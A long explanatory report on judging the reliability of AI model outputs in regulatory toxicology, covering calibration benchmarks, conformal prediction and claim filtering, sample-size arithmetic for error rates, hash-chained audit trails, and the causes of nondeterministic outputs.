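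People show the same pattern, and one explanation is purely statistical. Confidence that only partly follows difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The assessor could therefore find that the model is well calibrated over all 1,000 reports even though it is seriously overconfident on the worst scans.

Some newer models do well on questions designed to test calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice questions, including difficult sums, the exact wording of famous books and facts that nobody could look up, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores of the 15 models, at 0.103. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1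 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models.

A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Giving average accuracy as the confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.21 for the volunteer and 0.14 for Gemini, so the volunteer gained more from knowing which answers were doubtful. The result comes from one person, and the set mixes easy sums with unanswerable questions, which makes doubtful answers easier to spot than they would be among 1,000 similar reports.

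*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the test closest to the assessor's task. Models with search tools answered 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents, three times each. When the collection contained only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in each of its 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of its answers were correct. An operator could correct the average by relabelling every score as 83%, but this would not help anyone find the 21 wrong answers.

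Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. When it reported confidence of 90% or more, its confidence averaged 94.5% and its accuracy was 94.8%. After Sánchez added the irrelevant documents, its accuracy in this group fell to 88.9%, while its confidence hardly changed.

These figures probably overstate the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sánchez, of the company Toryx, found that his grading program had rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Under provisional corrected grading, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence of 80 or more fell from 72% to about 50% across six models. Comparisons between models are also uncertain because the test had only 41 questions.

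Calibration results for one task don't carry over to another. On medical questions, *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that GPT-5 reported slightly less confidence than its accuracy justified. GPT-4o reported too much, and its overconfidence hardly changed when the researchers added stronger signs of uncertainty to the questions. A Mistral model reported close to 100% confidence but got only about half the questions right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in mathematical proofs. When the models reported near-maximum confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. So GPT-5 was slightly underconfident in medicine, GPT-5.2 was almost exact on proofs, and a third OpenAI model was overconfident in finance. These are different versions,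 but a buyer who had seen only the proof results would have trusted the confidence scores in finance far too much.

### Long answers

A single confidence score for a long summary can show that something in it is probably wrong, but the assessor needs to know which claim. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks with long answers that a program can mark exactly, such as multiplying two matrices or listing every animal mentioned in a passage. Within a single answer, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7 for individual items, such as one number in a matrix, so their confidence scores were often little better than chance at locating an error. Scores for larger units, such as a whole row, worked better.

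Amit and colleagues also compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they reasoned before answering. Reasoning improved accuracy and ECE but lowered AUROC by 23% on average. ECE improved because accuracy rose, and they found no sign that reasoning improved calibration in any other way. For example, a model that always reports 98% confidence has an ECE of 0.18 when it is right 80% of the time and 0.03 when it is right 95% of the time.

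Errors in an answer also lead to further errors. When 15% of the preceding items in an answer were wrong, the next was right only about half the time. To check whether the early errors caused later ones, Amit and colleagues inserted errors into answers or corrected existing ones, then had the model continue. Inserting errors made later items less accurate, and correcting errors made them more accurate, but by a smaller amount. This is another reason for the assessor to have the assistant extract each value in a separate run instead of asking for one long table.

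Amit and colleagues found token probabilities more useful than stated confidence on these tasks, after converting them into calibrated percentages. Müller and colleagues used uncorrected scores and found both measures unreliable. The evidence for agreement between runs is strongest for questions with one short answer, such as the dose in report 412. The method is harder to apply to free text, where a program has to match claims across ten summaries. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead proposes training models to write long answers as separate claims, each with a confidence score, and to leave out low-scoring claims.

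### When the questions differ from those used for tuning

A confidence score that someone has tuned on one set of questions usually gets worse on others. Damani and colleagues tested the model they had trained on HotpotQA on six other sets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. This table compares the methods:

| Method | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on the other sets | AUROC on HotpotQA | AUROC on the other sets |
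|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model before this training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary reward, second model trained to score answers | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier term | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The probe lost most of its calibration. The model trained with the Brier term did best on the new questions. Its AUROC hardly fell, so its scores were still about as useful for deciding which answers to check first. But an ECE of 0.21 means a reported confidence of 90% could easily correspond to an accuracy of 70%. The model also sometimes reported high confidence in two answers that contradicted each other.

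Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained their probe on one question set and tested it on another. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it isn't trained on labelled examples. But someone still has to choose the entropy threshold above which an answer needs checking, and the right threshold may differ between clean reports and bad scans.

The 93% confidence for report 412 came from a scoring method that toxicologists had tested on 200 reports they had already read. If those 200 were all recent, and half of the full set of 1,000 reports are typewritten scans from the 1970s, the 93% may be far too high for an old report. The toxicologists should therefore pick the 200 at random from the full set.

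Even a random sample leaves a wide margin of error. If 900 of the 1,000 values have a score of 99%, about 180 of them will be in the sample, and the toxicologists should expect about two of those to be wrong. Finding two errors would fit the score, but would also be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. At 4%, the 900 values would contain 36 errors, instead of the 9 that the score implies.

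## Can statistical methods guarantee a maximum error rate?

A method called conformal prediction can guarantee a maximum error rate even when a model's confidence scores are badly calibrated. It returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The operator decides how often the set may miss the right answer, say in 10% of cases, and the method makes the sets large enough to stay within that limit. The share of sets that contain the right answer is called coverage.

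### From labelled reports to a set of answers

The usual version, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain it for numerical predictions, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. For the assessor's 1,000 animal studies, it could work like this:

1. Toxicologists read 99 reports, picked at random, and write down the right dose for each.
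2. The assistant assigns a probability to every candidate dose in these reports. A program then gives the right dose a score of 1 minus its probability, so a high score means that the assistant thought the right answer unlikely.
3. The program sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For every other report, the program returns all candidate doses with a score at or below the cut-off.

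Suppose the cut-off is 0.80 and, for report 412, the assistant gives the values 50, 5 and 500 probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Their scores are 0.33, 0.76 and 0.91, so the set contains 50 and 5, and the assessor knows she has to look at the report. If the cut-off were 0.50, the set would contain only 50, and report 412 would be one of the permitted misses.

In general, with *n* labelled cases and a permitted error rate *α*, the cut-off is the score at position

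(*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up

which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The guarantee requires the new report to be exchangeable with the 99 labelled ones, meaning that all possible orders of the 100 reports are equally probable. The new report's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, and whenever it is, the set contains the right dose.

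This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model still has 90% coverage, but its sets are large and may contain nearly every number in the report. The method also needs at least 9 labelled cases for a 90% target, 99 for 99%, and 999 for 99.9%. With only eight cases and a 90% target, the formula selects the ninth smallest score, which does not exist, so the program has to return every possible answer.

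The 90% is also an average over all the samples the toxicologists might have drawn. The cut-off from a single sample of 99 reports could easily have a coverage of 85% or 94%.

### Removing claims from a text

A set of all the summaries that might be right would be unusable. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, make the text less specific instead. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is compatible with many more birthplaces than "Lincoln was born on Sinking Spring Farm", so making a statement vaguer has the same effect as enlarging the set. Their method deletes the least certain claims until the remaining text meets the target error rate.

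Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 answer a question and split its answer into claims. GPT-4 then wrote five more answers, and each claim scored one point for every one of those five that contained it. Mohri and Hashimoto marked the claims in the calibration answers as correct or not by hand. For each calibration answer, they computed the lowest score threshold that would remove every false claim. They then applied the same formula as before to these thresholds to get the cut-off for new answers.

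The threshold can remove true claims along with false ones. If a summary has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the claim with a score of 3 is false, the threshold has to be above 3, which also removes the claim with a score of 1, even if it is true. In return, at a target of 90%, at least 90% of the shortened texts contain no false claims.

With a target of 80%, the method raised the share of GPT-4's short biographies without a false claim from between 25% and 30% to about 80%, and kept about half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of answers without a false claim from 78% to 93% and removed about a quarter of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it deleted his date and place of birth and some award nominations but kept the outline of his career. Each test used only 50 questions, and GPT-4 is now an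 old model.

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) reports a larger test on medical questions with the even older GPT-3.5. At a target of 90%, the method kept only 24% of the claims. A combination of four scores, tuned to keep as much text as possible, raised this to 39%.

They also tried fixing the amount of text kept and letting the guarantee vary. Their program chose a probability for each answer so that about 70% of the answer's claims would remain. When GPT-3.5 explained how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have removed nearly all of the answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across all the questions, the stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched the results well.

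In this study, GPT-3.5 also judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer, and other language models had written many of those answers. The guarantee therefore applies to errors as GPT-3.5 labelled them, which may differ from the claims' actual errors.

### Tests with retrieved sources

Giving the model documents does not remove the trade-off between reliability and the amount of text kept. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested two small models that searched Wikipedia in up to three steps. Without deletions, the sources fully supported between 56% and 76% of the answers. When text was deleted to meet a 95% target, the share rose to between 96% and 97%.

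But an empty answer contains no false claim, so it counts as a success. In one setting, more than 90% of the answers were empty. The table shows what remained at a target of 95% for one of these models, GPT-4o-mini, and for the recent GPT-6 Luna. The GPT-6 Luna figures come from a follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), in which the model decided whether to search again.

| Model and question set | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Remaining answers that the sources fully supported |
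|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

A stricter target does not always make the remaining answers more reliable. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of answers with any text left from 65% to 10%. The sources fully supported 70% of the remaining answers at the lower target and 72% at the higher one. On TriviaQA, the same change raised the fully supported share from 81% to 95%.

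The scores may be part of the reason, because they measure how similar a retrieved passage is to the search query and how similar the claim is to the passage. "The rats tolerated 50 milligrams" is about as similar to table 6 of report 412 as "the rats tolerated 5 milligrams", so these scores would probably not separate the two claims. Better scores need not take much computing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that small models trained to judge entailment did as well as large language models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computing.

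Rehman and Yeh also calibrated on just 30 answers at a time. For a target of 95%, the formula then gives the highest of the 30 thresholds, so a single false claim with a very high score can cause deletions in every later answer. They used only 60 questions per set. Each model judged its own claims, so it may have approved some of its own mistakes.

Filtering also can't add anything to an answer. Chen and colleagues therefore propose measuring how often the shortened text is empty and how often it still contains enough correct information to answer the question.

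### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

The guarantee can fail if the new cases are not exchangeable with the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues calibrated their filter on claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of answers without a false claim often fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones.

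Adding similar false claims to the calibration answers let the method meet its target again, but only if those claims were at least as common there as in the test. This also produced many more empty answers. An operator wouldn't normally know in advance how common such claims will be.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of calibrating on multiple-choice questions from one subject and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. All 16 open models, mostly from the Llama 2 generation, fell well short of the 90% coverage target on some pairs. For several models, coverage was too low on more than half of the pairs.

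Their remedy gives more weight to the calibration questions that resemble the new ones. A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. If the groups are the same size and the classifier gives a calibration question a 75% chance of being new, that question gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. Reweighting raised every model's median coverage and made severe shortfalls rarer, while the sets grew only modestly, but it did not restore 90% coverage on every pair. It also needs a batch of new questions in advance, though not their answers. The assessor could provide that, since she has all 1,000 reports from the start.

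Retrieval can also break exchangeability. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) used conformal prediction to choose which retrieved passages to give the model. This improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets, but the researchers warn that the guarantee does not hold in general because exchangeability depends on how the search program works. An authority that changes its search program, instructions or model should therefore label new cases and calibrate again.

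### A good average can hide a bad group

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average across all reports. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 reports are standard documents and 100 are old scans. If the sets contain the right dose for 95% of the standard reports and 45% of the scans, the total is 855 + 45 = 900, which is the promised 90%. If report 412 is one of the scans, the assessor's set for it is more likely to omit the right dose than to contain it. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of all patients but wrong for all those under 25.

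She would prefer a 90% guarantee for each individual report. Earlier work proved that no method can provide this for every possible kind of data unless its intervals are infinitely long on average. The proof applies to cases described by continuous measurements, where no two cases are exactly alike. Without further assumptions, no finite sample can rule out the possibility that a particular case behaves differently from all similar ones.

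Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A simple way to get this is to demand 99.5% coverage overall. Misses then make up at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fall in the same tenth of cases, the error rate there is at most 5%. But sets with 99.5% coverage are usually very large, and they proved that no other method can do substantially better.

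The problem is manageable if somebody names the groups in advance. The toxicologists could label 99 standard reports and 99 scans and compute a separate cut-off for each group. Both groups would then have 90% coverage, although the sets for the scans might contain many candidates. Cherian and colleagues developed a method that covers several groups at once, such as those defined by medical topic or data source.

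They tested it on biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, this time allowing up to three false claims in each. The basic method's error rate varied with the popularity of the page. The new method's error rate stayed close to the target in every group, because the filter removed more from the biographies of obscure people and less from those of famous ones.

Setting a separate cut-off for each group of reports helps only with differences that somebody has thought of. If the assistant's errors are concentrated in reports that list feed concentrations next to doses, separate cut-offs for scans and standard reports won't reveal this.

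### The applicability domain of toxicity models

Toxicologists already deal with this problem in models that predict whether a chemical is toxic from its molecular structure, known as quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models. Such a model may work well for alcohols and badly for metal compounds. Its users therefore define an applicability domain, the range of chemicals for which its predictions are valid. *Beyond Heuristics* quotes guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, under which the domain describes whether a model "will predict an endpoint for a specific chemical with a given reliability". (An endpoint is the effect that the model predicts, such as liver damage.)

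Users commonly define a model's applicability domain by similarity, so a chemical is inside the domain if it resembles those in the training data. According to *Uncertainty assessment of proarrhythmia predictions derived from multi-level in silico models*, methods based on the applicability domain are the most widely accepted way to assess the reliability of QSAR predictions. But *Beyond Heuristics* points out that a small change in structure can cause a large change in effect, so a model can be wrong about a chemical well inside its domain. It can also be right about an unfamiliar chemical if it has captured that chemical's mechanism of action.

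Conformal prediction adds an error rate to the model's applicability domain. *CPSign*, which presents software for conformal prediction, notes that a model's accuracy on a test set doesn't show how far to trust its prediction for an individual compound. A conformal model can return "toxic", "not toxic", both or neither. "Both" means that the data can't rule out either label at the chosen error rate, so the compound needs another test.

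*KnowTox* describes a system with 88 such models for assessing compounds early in their development. It separates three questions: whether the model applies to the compound, whether its predictions are reliable, and whether they are informative enough for a decision. The conformal models did well in internal tests but had problems on an outside dataset that was not exchangeable with the training data. The developers improved reliability by adjusting the scores according to the most similar known compounds, then made the predictions more decisive by training on equal-sized samples of each class.

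Users can also use the guarantee to test whether their data have changed. If a model with a 10% error target is wrong about 25% of a large batch of newly labelled compounds, the new compounds probably differ from the old ones. Morger, Svensson and colleagues (2021) applied conformal prediction to data that drift in this way in *Assessing the calibration in toxicological in vitro models with conformal prediction*.

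The assessor's authority could define an applicability domain for its assistant too, such as legible English-language reports of feeding studies in rats or mice with a complete dosing table. A toxicologist would read everything else. This would exclude the worst scans, but a legible copy of report 412 would be inside the domain, and the assistant could still mistake the feed concentration for the dose.

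### How many faultless cases show a low error rate?

An authority can also test a system as it stands, without sets or deletions. Suppose the assistant makes no mistake in *n* randomly chosen cases. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

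The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 30 faultless cases, the error rate could still be about 10%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 faultless cases, and more if the assistant makes any mistakes:

| Errors found in the test | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
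| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

Testers have to set the number of cases before testing starts. If they add cases after every error until the result looks good enough, they give a bad system extra chances to pass by luck. A good system can also fail by chance. One with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted maximum, would get through 3,000 cases without an error only 22% of the time.

The same figure limits conformal prediction. The method can guarantee 99.9% coverage with only 999 labelled cases, but that guarantee is an average over all the samples that might have been drawn. An operator who wants to be 95% confident that the cut-off from one sample gives at least 99.9% coverage needs 2,995 labelled cases, and has to set the cut-off at the highest of their scores.

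The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Running the assistant ten times on each of 300 reports does not produce 3,000 independent cases. A set of 3,000 reports from ten laboratories is not independent either if each laboratory has its own template, because an assistant that misreads one template is likely to misread it every time. The toxicologists' own readings must also be right more than 99.9% of the time, or the test will mostly measure their mistakes. A claim about old scans specifically requires testing about 3,000 old scans.

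Even a 0.1% error rate is too high for the exposure limit, because the chance that all 1,000 values are right is then only about 37%. To have a 95% chance of a list with no errors, the assessor would need an error rate of about 0.005% per value, and showing this would take about 60,000 cases with no errors. Having toxicologists read all 1,000 reports would cost far less.

Such tests are more worthwhile for a tool that will be used in many assessments, or for a task like compiling a reading list, where an error rate below 1% may be good enough and can be shown with 300 error-free cases. The results apply only to the version tested, so a new model from the vendor needs a new test.

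## Can an AI-aided decision be reconstructed and repeated?

Suppose that two years after the authority set its exposure limit, a manufacturer disputes the value the authority used for report 412. The manufacturer could ask the authority to reconstruct what happened, including which file the assistant read, what it returned and who accepted the result. It could also ask the authority to run the assistant again and get the same output, or to explain why the assistant returned that value.

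Reconstructing the decision requires records kept at the time. Repeating the output requires the same model, software and settings, and sometimes the same hardware. Explaining the output would require an account of the computation inside the model, which neither the records nor a second run provides. An authority can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Reconstruction matters most for the exposure limit, because the authority has to show what evidence it relied on, even if the assistant would return a different answer today.

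### An audit trail for one value

Suppose the assistant returned 50 for report 412, a checker flagged the value, and the assessor corrected it to 5. An adequate audit trail might contain these entries (all invented):

| Field | Entry for report 412 | What the authority couldn't show without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The report file and its hash, a code computed from its contents | That nobody has since replaced the file with a better scan |
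| Corpus version | List 7 of the 1,000 reports, dated 3 March | Which studies were available on the day |
| Model version | The vendor's dated version name, not just the product name | Which model produced the value |
| Prompt | The full text, including standing instructions and retrieved passages | Whether the assistant received table 6 with its headings |
| Settings | Temperature 0, seed and length limit, as sent to the vendor | Whether random sampling played a part |
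| Output | "50 mg/kg, page 37, table 6", before any program reformatted it | Whether the mistake came from the model or from later software |
| Checks | Quotation found; recomputed dose of 5 disagrees, so value flagged | That the checker worked |
| Reviewer | The assessor's name, the pages she opened, the time | That a person looked at the evidence |
| Change | 50 replaced by 5, because 50 is the concentration in feed | Who changed the value, and why |

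The correction should be a new entry, with the old value left in place. Failed attempts should also stay in the record. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, recommends giving each attempt its own identifier, because a later success can otherwise hide an earlier failure. If the assistant returned 50 twice and 5 on the third try, the assessor should see all three results.

### How chained hashes reveal tampering

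Such a record is weak evidence if somebody could have edited it unnoticed. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, protect the record with a chain of hashes. The hash function they use, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into a code of 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. The hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

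hashₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

Suppose entry 1 records the assistant's output of 50, entry 2 the correction to 5, and entry 3 the approval of the limit. An employee who wants to hide the assistant's mistake later changes the 50 in entry 1 to a 5. An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 1 will get a different hash from the stored one. If the employee replaces the stored hash too, the new hash won't match the copy in entry 2. To hide the change, the employee would have to recompute every hash from entry 1 onwards.

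He can do this if he controls the whole file, because SHA-256 is public and the computation is quick. He can also delete entry 3, since a chain that ends at entry 2 is still consistent. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has truncated it, but this works only if the auditors know from another source how the chain should end.

Two stronger options in the paper address this weakness. Each person or program that writes entries can sign them with a secret key, and the authority can deposit hashes with an outside timestamping service. If the authority deposits the latest hash every evening, nobody can rewrite an earlier day's entries without causing a mismatch with the deposited hash.

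### What a valid chain can miss

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, including its mistakes. Khatchadourian, who works at IBM, tested AI agents on invented financial cases. Agents are models that call other programs (tools) to complete a task. He found mistakes in his own logs, which recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models. His program had never sent that setting, so the models had run at the vendor's default.

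When the program couldn't find a valid decision in a model's reply, it also filled in a default, such as "quarantine" for faulty data. The log didn't distinguish these defaults from the model's own decisions. A hash chain would have preserved both errors, and it would not reveal events the software never logged, such as an employee pasting report 412 into a different chatbot. An authority can guard against some of these problems by storing the exact request and the raw reply, and by comparing a sample of entries with the vendor's own records.

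### What researchers have built and tested

Ojewale and colleagues divide an audit system into three parts. One captures events from the software and from people, another stores them in the hash chain, and the third lets auditors search and verify them. Each human decision has its own entry, which records the person responsible, the reasons and any conditions, so an auditor can see whether somebody approved a model before it went into use.

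They built a small open-source Python library that implements a basic version of all this, but they didn't measure its speed or storage needs, or study whether auditors could use it. Their two cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and an assistant that drafts medical notes, are hypothetical. The library shows that such a trail takes little code, but they leave it to future research to find out whether a trail changes what organisations do.

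By default, the library's component for monitoring a running model stores hashes of requests and replies instead of the full text. This protects private information, but it would not be enough for report 412. The authority could use a hash to confirm that a saved copy of the output was genuine, but not to recover a lost output.

In *LAAF*, a review published in August, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) focus more on who is accountable for each part of the record. Their framework has four layers: the model and its origin, the application built around it, human review, and the organisation's governance. In the toxicology case, the vendor would be accountable for the model version, the assistant's developers for its prompts and retrieval, the assessor for accepting the value, and the authority for handling the manufacturer's complaint. Each layer also needs traceable decisions, named people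 and continuous monitoring.

Chaturvedi and colleagues drew the framework from a review of 122 studies. They present it as an unvalidated synthesis, and they built no software. In their comparison with other frameworks, only theirs meets all seven criteria, but they chose the criteria and did the scoring themselves.

More usefully, they found that general logging is mature, but that there is no standard format for recording the model version, prompt, retrieved documents and settings behind each output. Two authorities could therefore both claim to keep a full audit trail while storing different fields. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but this requirement alone does not ensure that they record the nine fields in the table.

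### Why the same prompt can give different outputs

Some of the variation comes from sampling, which an operator can switch off by setting the temperature to zero. Hosted models' outputs still vary at this setting because the scores for possible next tokens can change slightly from run to run.

The changes come from rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects their results, and a language model adds a huge number of values for every token.

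Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that when a language model gives different outputs for the same input, the cause is mostly not the unpredictable order in which the many parts of a graphics processor finish their work, although people often blame this. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gave exactly the same result every time.

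According to the lab, an AI company, the main cause is the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. The fastest way to split up the additions depends on the batch size, which varies with how many other customers are using the server. If all customers sent the same requests again, in the same batches, the outputs would be the same. But the assessor can't record or control other people's requests, so even a complete record of her own leaves out something that can affect the output.

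A rounding difference changes the chosen token only when the two highest scores are almost equal. In the earlier example, where 50 had a score of 2 and 5 had a score of 1, rounding would make no difference, but it might if the scores were 2.0001 and 2.0000. Longer outputs are more likely to contain such a change. If near-ties change one token in 1,000 on average, a one-token answer will almost always repeat, but a 1,000-token text will differ somewhere about 63% of the time. After the first difference, the model continues from a different text, so the rest of the two outputs can be very different.

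*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) found that batch size and the number and version of processors can all change a model's responses significantly, most of all in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

### One prompt, 1,000 times

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birth date of 11 May 1918. The model then continued with "Queens, New York" in 992 runs and "New York City" in the other eight. Both are true, so outputs can vary without any being wrong.

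The lab then replaced the programs that do the additions with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were now identical, but the new versions are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first new version and 42 seconds with an improved one, which is still about 62% longer than the standard. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of another serving program reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

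Anyone who runs their own model can make its outputs repeatable, at least on the same hardware and software. Customers of a hosted model depend on the vendor to offer repeatable outputs.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) calls language models "nearly deterministic" and cites an experiment in which more than 98% of tokens were the same when researchers regenerated an output with fixed sampling settings. The remaining differences may only affect wording, but a single token can also change a dose from 5 to 50. An average over all tokens therefore gives little information about whether the dose will repeat.

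### Repeatability in financial tasks

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) measured how often five models repeated their outputs on tasks that banks might give them: answering questions about the annual reports of three large American banks, turning questions into database queries, and writing short client summaries in a fixed format. The study ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for 480 runs in total. The table shows the share of outputs at temperature zero that were identical, character for character.

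| Model | Questions on annual reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Raising the temperature to 0.2 lowered the share for questions on annual reports to between 12.5% and 88%. The first four models still wrote identical database queries every time, probably because a query leaves little room for rewording.

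The numbers in the models' names give their approximate size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that only the small models, with 7 or 8 billion, are consistent enough for regulated financial work, and that very large ones are inherently inconsistent. The Feynman experiment contradicts the second claim, because Thinking Machines Lab made a model about twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B perfectly repeatable by changing only how the software did its arithmetic. The models Khatchadourian and Franco tested differed in more than size. Qwen, for example, ran on a local machine and the others on IBM's cloud service. Both researchers work for IBM, which makes Granite.

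Sixteen runs are also too few to establish perfect consistency. A model that gave a different output in one run out of six would still have about a 5% chance of producing 16 identical outputs.

Counting every changed character is stricter than the toxicology case requires, because the authority needs the same dose and source span but not the same sentence. But comparing only the final decision can be too lenient. In his later study of 2,957 runs, Khatchadourian compared the agents' decisions separately from their tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of the faulty-data cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first also called the tool that alerts a human.

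Measured consistency also depends on the number of runs. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs only 43% of the time. A vendor can therefore make a product look more consistent by using fewer runs.

### When the model changes or disappears

Repeating a run is harder still if the model has changed. Vendors update a hosted model's weights, safety filters and hidden instructions after release, and Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that customers typically can't require vendors to notify them. Faults in the serving software can also change outputs even when the model stays the same. Khatchadourian and Franco cite Anthropic's September 2025 report that a wrongly compiled sampling program had caused random anomalies in Claude's outputs, but only at certain batch sizes.

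The authority can check for unannounced changes to the assistant by running it every week on the same 50 reports and comparing the values. If an update changes 5% of all values, the test has a 92% chance of showing at least one difference. If it changes only 1%, the chance falls to 39%. The test could therefore easily miss a change that affects only a few reports, such as those with a feed concentration next to the dose.

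Vendors also retire old models, and after that nobody outside the company can repeat a run. An authority can ask in its contract for a fixed version, advance notice of changes and a minimum period of availability. It can also choose an open model and keep a copy of the weights. It would then also have to preserve the serving software, and perhaps the hardware, because the same weights can give different outputs on another processor.

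The documents have to stay the same too. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which an agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter supplies frozen tool responses. If the assistant searches a database that has grown by 200 reports, a live rerun may give a different answer even though the model hasn't changed. A replay with the original passages would show whether the model gives the same answer from the same evidence.

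### Repeatable and wrong

Perfect repetition is not evidence that an output is correct, as Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge about their own results. One of the most consistent systems in Khatchadourian's later study was a version of Granite that gave the same decision in all eight runs of every case. It never used any tools, so it never looked up the customer or checked a sanctions list.

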